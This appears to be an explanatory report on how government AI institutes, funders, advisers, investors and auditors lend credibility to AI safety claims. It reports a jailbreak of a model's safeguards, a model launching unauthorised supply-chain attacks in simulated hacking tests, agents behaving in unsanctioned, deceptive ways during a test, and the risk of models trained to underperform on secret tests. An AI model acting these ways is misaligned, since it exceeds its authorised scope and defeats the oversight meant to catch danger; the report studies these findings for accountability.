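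CAISI's director, Chris Fall, described its work as "measurement science" for understanding advanced AI and its effects on national security. Measuring what a model can do isn't enough to decide whether to release it.

The public may still take a government institute's involvement as a verdict on safety, because the government was the most popular choice of AI certifier in the Swiss survey by Scharowski and colleagues.

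### OpenAI's claims and the institute's findings

UK AISI's work on three OpenAI models shows how differently a test can bear on a developer's claim.

| | GPT-5.5's safeguards | GPT-6 Astra's behaviour | Hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI claimed | It had fixed a universal jailbreak | Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope | GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level |
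| What UK AISI tested | Whether experts could get past the safeguards | Whether the model made attacks that nobody had authorised | Whether the models could break into a well-protected company network |
| Conditions | UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration | Simulations | A simulated network, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled |
| What it found | A universal jailbreak, after six hours | More unauthorised attacks of one kind than by earlier OpenAI models | Both models succeeded in every completed run |
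| Support for OpenAI's claim | None for the fix | Evidence against it, in a narrow setting | Strong |
| Visible effect on release | OpenAI reported a fix | None; UK AISI posted its finding 25 days after release | None; GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months |

UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model was the second to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, though nobody was actively defending the network.

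OpenAI published a seven-point summary for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, 3 September 2026. The summary, *Safety overview* (2026), says that Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The summary mentions external testing for jailbreaks but names no institute. OpenAI's much longer system card reports UK AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, but fewer people are likely to read it.

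On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software or services that the target relies on. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model might behave better on most ordinary coding tasks and worse in a hacking exercise, where an unauthorised shortcut would help it win. But a customer who planned to use Astra for security work and read only the summary would have got the wrong impression of the risk that mattered most.

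None of these cases shows the institute delaying a release. The institute may have more influence in private. The British government says it helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used, and a developer can fix a weakness without announcing it.

### Why confirming a danger is easier than confirming safety

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the British government's National Cyber Security Centre.

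The UK's hardest cyber test so far is Zero Energy. Its designers gave it stronger security controls, had the design reviewed and planted no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

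The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical". In August OpenAI explained that a model can reach this rating either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported the rating. Those results are mainly evidence for the second criterion, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

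The institute's support makes it more believable that OpenAI measured this danger honestly. A developer might prefer a lower rating because a higher one calls for more safeguards, and an outside test makes understating the danger riskier. But a high rating can also be good advertising, as with Irregular's results.

The result is much weaker support for a claim that Astra is safe to use, because OpenAI's case for releasing it rests on safeguards and the institute tested it with those disabled. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Other safeguards, such as account monitoring, may catch many of those, but Zero Energy provides no evidence about how many.

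Showing that the safeguards hold would have been harder than showing that the model can break in. One successful break-in demonstrates the capability, but to show that safeguards hold, a tester has to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. Testing safeguards also takes more trials. If a model succeeds in 12 independent runs out of 12, one can be 95% confident that its true success rate in that setting is at least 78%. If safeguards resist 12 independent attacks out of 12, the same calculation allows for a failure rate of up to 22%. A success rate of at least 78% is alarming enough to act on, but a possible failure rate of 22% would be no comfort for a product with a very large number of users.

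### The unpublished American framework

The United States has a second route for government testing that gives a larger role to security agencies. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agency that contains CAISI is only consulted on the design of the process.

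Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The order also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

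A developer that says it took part in this framework therefore tells readers very little about safety. The order concerns hacking ability, so a model could complete the process without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons or deceives its users. The government also designates a model because it is powerful, so taking part in the early-access scheme is more a sign of danger than of safety, although cooperating with the government may well reduce that danger.

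Readers can't learn much more because the administration has kept the framework secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying the framework was complete by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported the next day that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only selected companies would know the details.

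On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release the framework. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies entrench themselves. Stan (2026) made a similar point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

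Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had by then sued for the documents. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order's text contradicts this, because it bans mandatory approval. But the lawyers on Mondaq think taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage. If they are right, a company's participation is even less informative, since nearly every leading developer would join whatever it thought of its model.

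The lawsuit has produced only a list of documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October, which withheld all 30 records, a total of 60 pages. One is a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions from the freedom of information law, including the one for classified information. That is odd because Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) had described the framework as unclassified, unlike the tests and thresholds.

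Hiding the tests makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid being designated. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who sees the results or what happens after an alarming one. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't judge whether the government's involvement would have revealed a serious problem.

### Public money and political aims

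Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and CEPA, a think tank, points out that they also have national security information that AI companies lack. A private group can measure whether a model gives correct instructions for an attack, but intelligence agencies are more likely to know which attacks hostile groups are attempting and where they get stuck. The NCSC's part in designing Zero Energy is a modest example of this expertise. The agency also used the result, telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

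A government can also act on bad evaluation results, whereas METR can only publish them and hope that someone else acts. The AI Security Institute says its evaluations give governments evidence for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

Governments that want to know whether AI is dangerous also want their AI industries to grow. When the British government announced its institute's first trends report, it called AI central to its "mission of national renewal". In the United States, CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Both institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. A change of government or political mood can alter what an institute looks for, even if no developer asks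 for it.

UK AISI's record gives little sign that such aims have softened its findings. It has published unwelcome results about OpenAI's models and about itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of its hacking tests, which involved the code-sharing site GitHub. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It notified GitHub and had changed its own security arrangements by October. The disclosure was embarrassing for an organisation whose job is to test AI safely, and its willingness to publish it makes its other reports somewhat more credible.

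Voluntary access is a harder problem because it affects even an institute with perfect motives. A developer that disliked a report could withhold its next model until release day. The institute could then test the public version, but it would lose the chance to find problems before release and perhaps to test the model without safeguards.

Institutes in other countries could help catch political influence and mistakes in each other's work. Britain, the United States and eight other members launched an international network in November 2024. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart and a joint statement with Germany. The institutes' results would add the most credibility if they used different tests. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which makes it easier for others to repeat its work, including any flaws.

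CEPA worries that companies will face a confusing mix of national standards. That could also make it easier for developers to choose whichever institute suits them best.

When an institute publishes nothing about a model, it is hard to know why. The institute may not have tested the model, may have found nothing of interest, or may have found something too dangerous to describe. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't game them, and it can't publish every result because many contain sensitive material. The public could therefore be least likely to hear about the worst findings. Each institute could reduce this uncertainty by listing the models and versions it has tested, with dates and the risks covered, even when it must keep the findings secret. The list would also prevent developers from citing a test of one version as if it covered another.

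## Universities, expert advisers and investors

Most of the universities, advisers and investors named by AI developers have never tested a model. A university may take a company's money for research unrelated to the company's claims, an adviser may comment on a plan, and an investor buys a share of future profits. A developer can still display all their names, so what each partner adds to a safety claim depends first on what the developer asked it to do.

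### When a company funds research

The best evidence on how funding affects research comes from medicine. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. Their review covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored research was 1.27 times as likely as other research to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independently funded trials found that a drug worked, one would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials to find the same.

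Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). The difference in results probably comes from choices that those checks miss, such as testing a drug against a weak dose of its rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. It could also arise innocently, if companies pay for large trials only when they have good reason to expect success.

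The evidence on side effects is less clear. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* recounts that an earlier version of the review, based on 48 studies, found that sponsored research was less likely to report harms. The 2017 version had too little data on harms to show a clear difference.

Sharing the cost with another funder may reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that also had other funding. But the difference may arise because other funders choose different questions, and heavily cited trials are not typical.

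In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued that large technology companies fund academics for some of the same reasons tobacco companies once did. These include looking socially responsible, influencing which questions scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics to promote. They examined 135 computer scientists working on AI at four leading North American universities. Of the 83 whose funding they could determine, 48 (58%) had received money from a large technology company.

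That figure shows how common the ties are, but not that they changed anyone's findings. The comparison with tobacco is also contentious, since a computer science department has many good reasons to work with the companies that own the largest computers. The more plausible worry is that academics could publish only accurate results and still leave their funders' weakest claims unexamined, and readers would not notice the studies that were never done.

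### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and the announcement included comments from Fields Medal winners on how hard the problems were. Epoch kept the problems unpublished. The technology site Ars Technica reported that this was to prevent AI companies from training on them.

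In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but it explained the terms only after criticism in January 2025. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and to the answers to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising that set of 50, and bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that some of Epoch's earlier statements could have given the impression that the set already existed.

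Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was paying for their work, and Epoch's accounts of why differ slightly. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who funded the benchmark and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch later said that it needed permission from the company to reveal OpenAI's involvement, but could have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Both accounts could be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI, but then Epoch could still have told the mathematicians the fact that mattered most to them. Epoch apologised for its poor communication and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part.

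Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, The Decoder reported. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on them. But a developer can gain an advantage without training on the answers, for example by using the problems to decide which version of a model to develop further. The Fields medallists' comments supported the claim that the problems were hard, but they could not show that o3's score was a fair measure of its ability, because that depended on who had seen the answers.

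Although OpenAI had paid Epoch, Epoch had kept the right to test any model and publish the results. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, well below the figure announced in December. The December figure could still have been correct, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But customers learned from Epoch's test that the model they could buy did much less well than the one in the announcement.

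### Two audits of hiring software

In 2020, two companies that sell software for screening job applicants each paid outsiders to check it for bias. HireVue, which analyses recorded interviews and games, hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. The other company, pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games, hired computer scientists at Northeastern University.

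Both audits used the "four-fifths rule", which US regulators apply to hiring. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the regulators may investigate.

| | HireVue and ORCAA | pymetrics and Northeastern |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use of ready-made tests, for candidates early in their careers | Whether the software checked new models against the four-fifths rule before release |
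| Evidence | Company documents and interviews with staff, a customer and advocates for candidates | Source code, documents, seven completed models and the full data for one of them |
| Payment | HireVue paid; amount not public | $104,465, paid to the university before it delivered its findings |
| Publication | HireVue released the report, with conditions on access | The researchers could publish, after giving pymetrics 30 days to respond |
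| Main finding | The tests "work as advertised" on fairness and bias | The software applied the rule as pymetrics claimed |

A privacy group had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 (Fortune, 2021). When HireVue (2021) announced the audit, it quoted ORCAA's favourable finding and called the case ORCAA had examined "a representative use case". But ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) had warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had also taken HireVue's word on whether the company had fixed the problems they discussed.

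HireVue replied that it had published the report and that its press release specified the scope. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist said that ORCAA had asked to study a single use, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates take. The reply is partly fair, since a careful reader of the release could have seen that the audit was narrow. But by using the word "representative", HireVue invited readers to apply the result to its other products, which ORCAA had said they should not do.

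O'Neil's record as a critic probably made the audit more persuasive, but ORCAA had not examined the software's code or the data used to train it. The audit did lead to at least one improvement. HireVue found that its system sent applicants from ethnic minorities to human reviewers more often, mainly because they gave more very short answers, and changed how it handled those answers.

The Northeastern researchers put more effort into protecting their independence. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they kept their tests secret from pymetrics and tried, but failed, to trick the software into approving a biased model. They also found that no automatic check stopped a pymetrics employee from releasing an untested model, though the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second person's review. Northeastern University's contract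 let pymetrics request the removal of confidential information, but not otherwise edit the findings or limit their publication. Wilson published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report in *Algorithm Audits*.

The contract also let pymetrics use the university's name and logo in a press release about the relationship. Four pymetrics employees became co-authors of the academic paper, although the researchers wrote the original report alone and said that pymetrics had not altered their methods or results.

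Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the academics' audit of pymetrics much more thorough than ORCAA's audit of HireVue, and accused HireVue of misrepresenting its audit. It noted that the academics had other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on auditing contracts. That may help explain the difference, but two audits aren't enough to separate the effect of money from the effects of skills, methods and the clients' wishes.

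### What the better audit left out

Christo Wilson, who led the Northeastern team, told HR Brew (2022) that "overall, they passed the audit", but stressed that he had not tested whether the games were a valid way to choose employees. The researchers had agreed before starting not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule, and they did not examine its yearly checks on how models treated real applicants. The chief executive of pymetrics described the audit more broadly, as meant to ensure that the company's tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". That wording is Axios's paraphrase, reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*.

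Six years later, other researchers checked the outcomes for real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications that pymetrics had screened from December 2018 to December 2022. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% fell short of the four-fifths rule by more than chance could easily explain. These positions were popular, and about 26% of applications from Black candidates went to a position that put them at a disadvantage.

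pymetrics' own analysis had missed this because it combined all the positions. Across the whole dataset, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is comfortably above 0.8. A simple example shows how combining positions can hide a problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white candidates apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the software recommends 30 Black candidates and 50 white ones, a ratio of 0.6. For the second, it recommends 80 and 70. Together that makes 110 and 120, a ratio of 0.92, and the problem with the first job disappears from view.

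These results don't show that Wilson's team made a mistake. The team had checked that pymetrics tested its models on a prepared set of players before release, and the people who later applied for a particular job could differ from those players. But an employer who relied on the audit could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues' figures are also limited, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race.

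Northeastern's name appears on both pieces of work because a researcher on the 2026 study also works there. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which question the researchers asked. pymetrics deserves credit for supplying the data for the later study under terms that gave it no power to edit or block the findings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that the researchers worry the outcome could discourage other companies from doing the same. The company's current owner did not respond to his request for comment.

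### OpenAI's council on well-being

Expert councils usually give advice in private, and the company decides what to do with it. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced specialists in psychology, mental health and technology from institutions including Harvard, Georgia Tech and Northwestern. They were to advise, ask questions and help define healthy uses of AI. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It did not give the council a veto or say whether members could publish their advice or would be paid.

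Advice can still change a product. OpenAI said it consulted individual members while developing parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress.

The council faced a harder test over "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic material. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan in the same month that OpenAI announced the council. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks.

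In March, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported. The council may have influenced that decision, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that staff and investors also objected, and the company had already delayed the feature twice.

The council seems to have done its job well, since its members saw a problem and told the company. But the public learned of their objection from a newspaper. Without that article, anyone who knew OpenAI had a well-being council might have assumed the council supported adult mode, or at least had not objected. OpenAI could prevent such misunderstandings by publishing the council's formal recommendations with its own replies, as it did for the outside reviewers of gpt-oss.

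Advisers also appear at company events. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) describes an October panel that included Mathilde Cerioli, a member of the council, and the head of the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's chief of global affairs moderated and talked about ChatGPT for Teens, which the company had launched in August. Some of the audience may have thought the panelists were vouching for the product's safety, though speaking there did not commit them to that view.

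### How a famous investor changes a young firm's reception

Investors are influenced by who else has invested. In *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (1999), Stuart, Hoang and Hybels studied 301 young biotechnology firms, most of which had no finished product. Firms with prominent investors and business partners went public sooner and at higher valuations. The benefit was greatest for firms whose quality was hardest to judge. Because prominent investors may choose better firms, Stuart and colleagues accounted for many measurable differences between firms, and they concluded that much of the benefit came from the partners' status.

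Megginson and Weiss (1991), in *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings*, compared 320 firms backed by venture capitalists (professional investors in young companies) with 320 similar firms that were not. All went public between 1983 and 1987. When buyers are unsure of a firm, it usually has to sell its shares at a discount, so their price jumps on the first day of trading. The average jump was 7.1% for the firms with venture capital and 11.9% for the others, a difference worth nearly $1 million to a firm selling $20 million of shares. Megginson and Weiss argued that venture capitalists could certify a firm's quality because they kept large stakes after the sale and would need buyers' trust in later offerings.

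In 2004, however, Lee and Wahal found that from 1980 to 2000 the first-day jump in share price was larger for firms with venture capital, especially during the internet boom. One possible reason is that young venture capital firms rush companies onto the stock market to build their own reputations. Both studies measure how buyers received the shares, so neither can show whether the companies' products were safe.

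### What investors check

Careful investors carry out due diligence before investing, to examine whether the company is worth its price. They read accounts and contracts, check who owns the technology, look for lawsuits, and talk to customers and the founders' former colleagues. In a survey of venture capitalists by Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, published in 2020, firms reported spending an average of 118 hours on due diligence per deal and calling 10 references. AI investors may also hire specialists to assess a model, but mainly to learn whether it will sell.

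An investor who discovers a serious danger may still have good reason to invest. Suppose a stake costs $100 million and has a 30% chance of being worth $500 million and a 70% chance of being worth nothing, so it is worth $150 million on average. If the investor then learns of a separate 10% chance that a disaster will destroy the company, the average falls to $135 million, which is still more than the stake costs. The investment would remain profitable on average until the chance of disaster reached one in three. Most people would not call a product with a 10% chance of disaster safe, but an investor could reasonably put money into it. Even if the disaster did $10 billion of damage to other people, the investor would lose only the $100 million.

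Investors may also rely on one another. Theranos, a company that falsely claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, had former secretaries of state on its board and raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A lawyer who had invested in Theranos introduced it to several of the wealthy families who became its largest backers. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, sent investors reports with the logos of Pfizer and another drug company, neither of which had written or approved them. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

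FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had raised nearly $2 billion from well-known investors. Temasek, which is owned by Singapore's government, lost $275 million. It said it had spent about eight months on due diligence and had reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit. Later investors could be reassured by the earlier ones, but ten investors who trust the same accounts provide little more evidence than one. Fraud on this scale is rare, and it can fool careful people. The two cases show that a company can have many respected backers even when nobody has checked its central claim.

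### Microsoft and OpenAI's safety board

A large investor can sometimes negotiate real powers over safety. The best-documented example among AI developers is the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shares with Microsoft, its largest early corporate investor. In a 2023 reply to the British government, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them. Models that reached certain capability levels would go to the board for review before release. OpenAI said in the same year that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy such models. The companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

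On paper, this is much stronger than an ordinary stake, because Microsoft's representatives could examine a model and object to its release. But Microsoft also wanted to put OpenAI's models into its own products. A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. When The New York Times published a similar account in 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that it had used an early version of the model in a small share of searches before the board had reviewed it.

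In this case the investor bypassed the check and the developer urged caution. People might expect the reverse when they hear that a large shareholder helps oversee safety. The board may have delayed or improved other releases, so this one lapse does not make it worthless.

Other large investors have much less formal power. Court documents obtained by The New York Times in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or right to send a board observer. These limits protect Anthropic's independence from a competitor, but they also mean that Google's investment was not evidence that Google was supervising Anthropic's safety work.

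### Why investors might still care about safety

Investors lose money when a company causes a disaster, and they can demand information that the public never sees. Large investors can require regular reports as a condition of investing. A founder who lies to investors risks prison, and Elizabeth Holmes was imprisoned for defrauding those who backed Theranos. Investors can also object to a product even if they have no formal power to block it. Android Authority, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's investors worried that ChatGPT's adult mode carried too much risk for a fairly small commercial benefit.

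The investors' reasoning also shows the limits of this protection. They reportedly weighed the risk against the money adult mode could earn, so a more profitable product with the same dangers might have gone ahead. Investors, like the customers of certified products, also have little reason to worry about harms to strangers.

Investors who find a problem have little reason to tell anyone outside the company, because bad news would lower the value of their stake. They may instead press the company to fix it, sell quietly or decline to invest again. So even an excellent private investigation may never help a reader who sees only the investor's name. Donors who fund evaluators while holding stakes in developers can face a similar conflict.

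Public share sales are a partial exception, because securities law requires companies to disclose important risks to every potential buyer. Anthropic announced in such a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This told readers more than a list of shareholders would, because the statement was specific and the company could face legal consequences if it was wrong.

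## Independence rules for auditors and their results

The accounts in a securities filing must carry an independent auditor's opinion, and in the United States the audited company has always paid for it. Financial auditing therefore has the longest record of what independence rules can achieve when the audited company pays.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. A month before the bankruptcy, it admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million.

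Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Several of Enron's finance managers had once worked for Andersen.

The fees Enron paid were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose this client. The Houston partners who ran the account had much more at stake. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed Enron's aggressive accounting, noted that Enron's fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from Enron matters.

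Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm, which had employed 85,000 people, had collapsed. Losing its reputation can destroy an auditor, but that risk may not be enough to deter bad audits, because Andersen already faced it when it approved Enron's accounts.

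Only four very large audit firms remained, which made each of them harder to punish. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted to helping clients evade tax, and the Justice Department accepted a $456 million settlement instead of putting the firm on trial. Even fewer evaluators can examine a leading AI model, so a future regulator could also find it hard to punish one of them.

### What the Sarbanes–Oxley Act changed

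Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must now choose the auditor and set its fee, which managers had often done. The act also bans auditors from selling their audit clients most of the services that had compromised Andersen, including internal auditing and the design of financial systems. Auditors can still give these clients tax advice if the committee agrees.

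The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can keep the client indefinitely. An auditor must wait a year before becoming a client's finance chief, or the firm cannot audit that client. Separate SEC rules forbid most joint business ventures between an auditor and its client, so a firm with partnerships like Accenture's with Anthropic could not audit Anthropic's accounts.

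An older SEC rule makes it harder for a company to quietly replace an auditor that disagrees with it. A company that changes auditors has four business days to announce the change and must disclose any recent disagreements. The former auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. No comparable rule would apply if an AI developer replaced an evaluator.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. A compulsory levy on listed companies provides most of its income, so the firms it inspects can't threaten to take their business elsewhere. The board carries out yearly inspections of firms with more than 100 listed clients and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, concentrating on risky ones, then read the working papers and question the staff.

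In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. The inspected audits are not a representative sample, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it may still be correct. But in a fifth of the audits inspected at these firms, the most respected in the field, the auditor had done less checking than its signature implied.

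The board's public reports leave out the names of the companies whose audits were deficient. They also leave out criticisms of a firm's general quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to improve quickly, but investors usually can't find out whether an auditor did a poor job at a particular company.

Inspections also lose their value if firms know what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly by hiring the board's staff, and used the lists to review its files in advance. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. An AI evaluator that relies on secret tests faces the same risk when its staff move to developers.

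### Did the rules improve audits?

Inspection has the best evidence. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive.

Some countries refused to let the American board inspect their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. China had long refused inspections but gave the board full access in 2022. Inspectors then found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined there.

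Inspection also makes auditors more credible. According to a 2017 study by Aobdia and Shroff, auditors outside the United States gained 4% to 6% in market share after the board published its inspection reports on them. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings once its auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This credibility seems partly deserved, because the other studies suggest that inspected auditors did better work.

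The evidence for rotation is weaker. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), who used the board's own data, found no decline in audit quality as American partners approached their five-year limit, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found more encouraging results in China, where auditors made clients correct their accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner who knows a successor will soon read the files has a good reason to fix any problems in them. But knowledge is also lost when people are replaced. That loss may matter more in AI, where an evaluator could spend months learning how a developer's systems work.

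Studies of consulting don't fully support the ban either. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at services that Congress restricted and found no consistent link between companies having to correct their accounts and buying financial-system design or internal auditing from their auditors. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections. The ban may still have been useful, because corrections reveal only the errors that somebody found, and investors may reasonably distrust an auditor who also sells consulting. But inspecting auditors' work seems to have achieved more than restricting their other business.

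### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's leading share index in 2018. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. EY, another of the four largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for about a decade.

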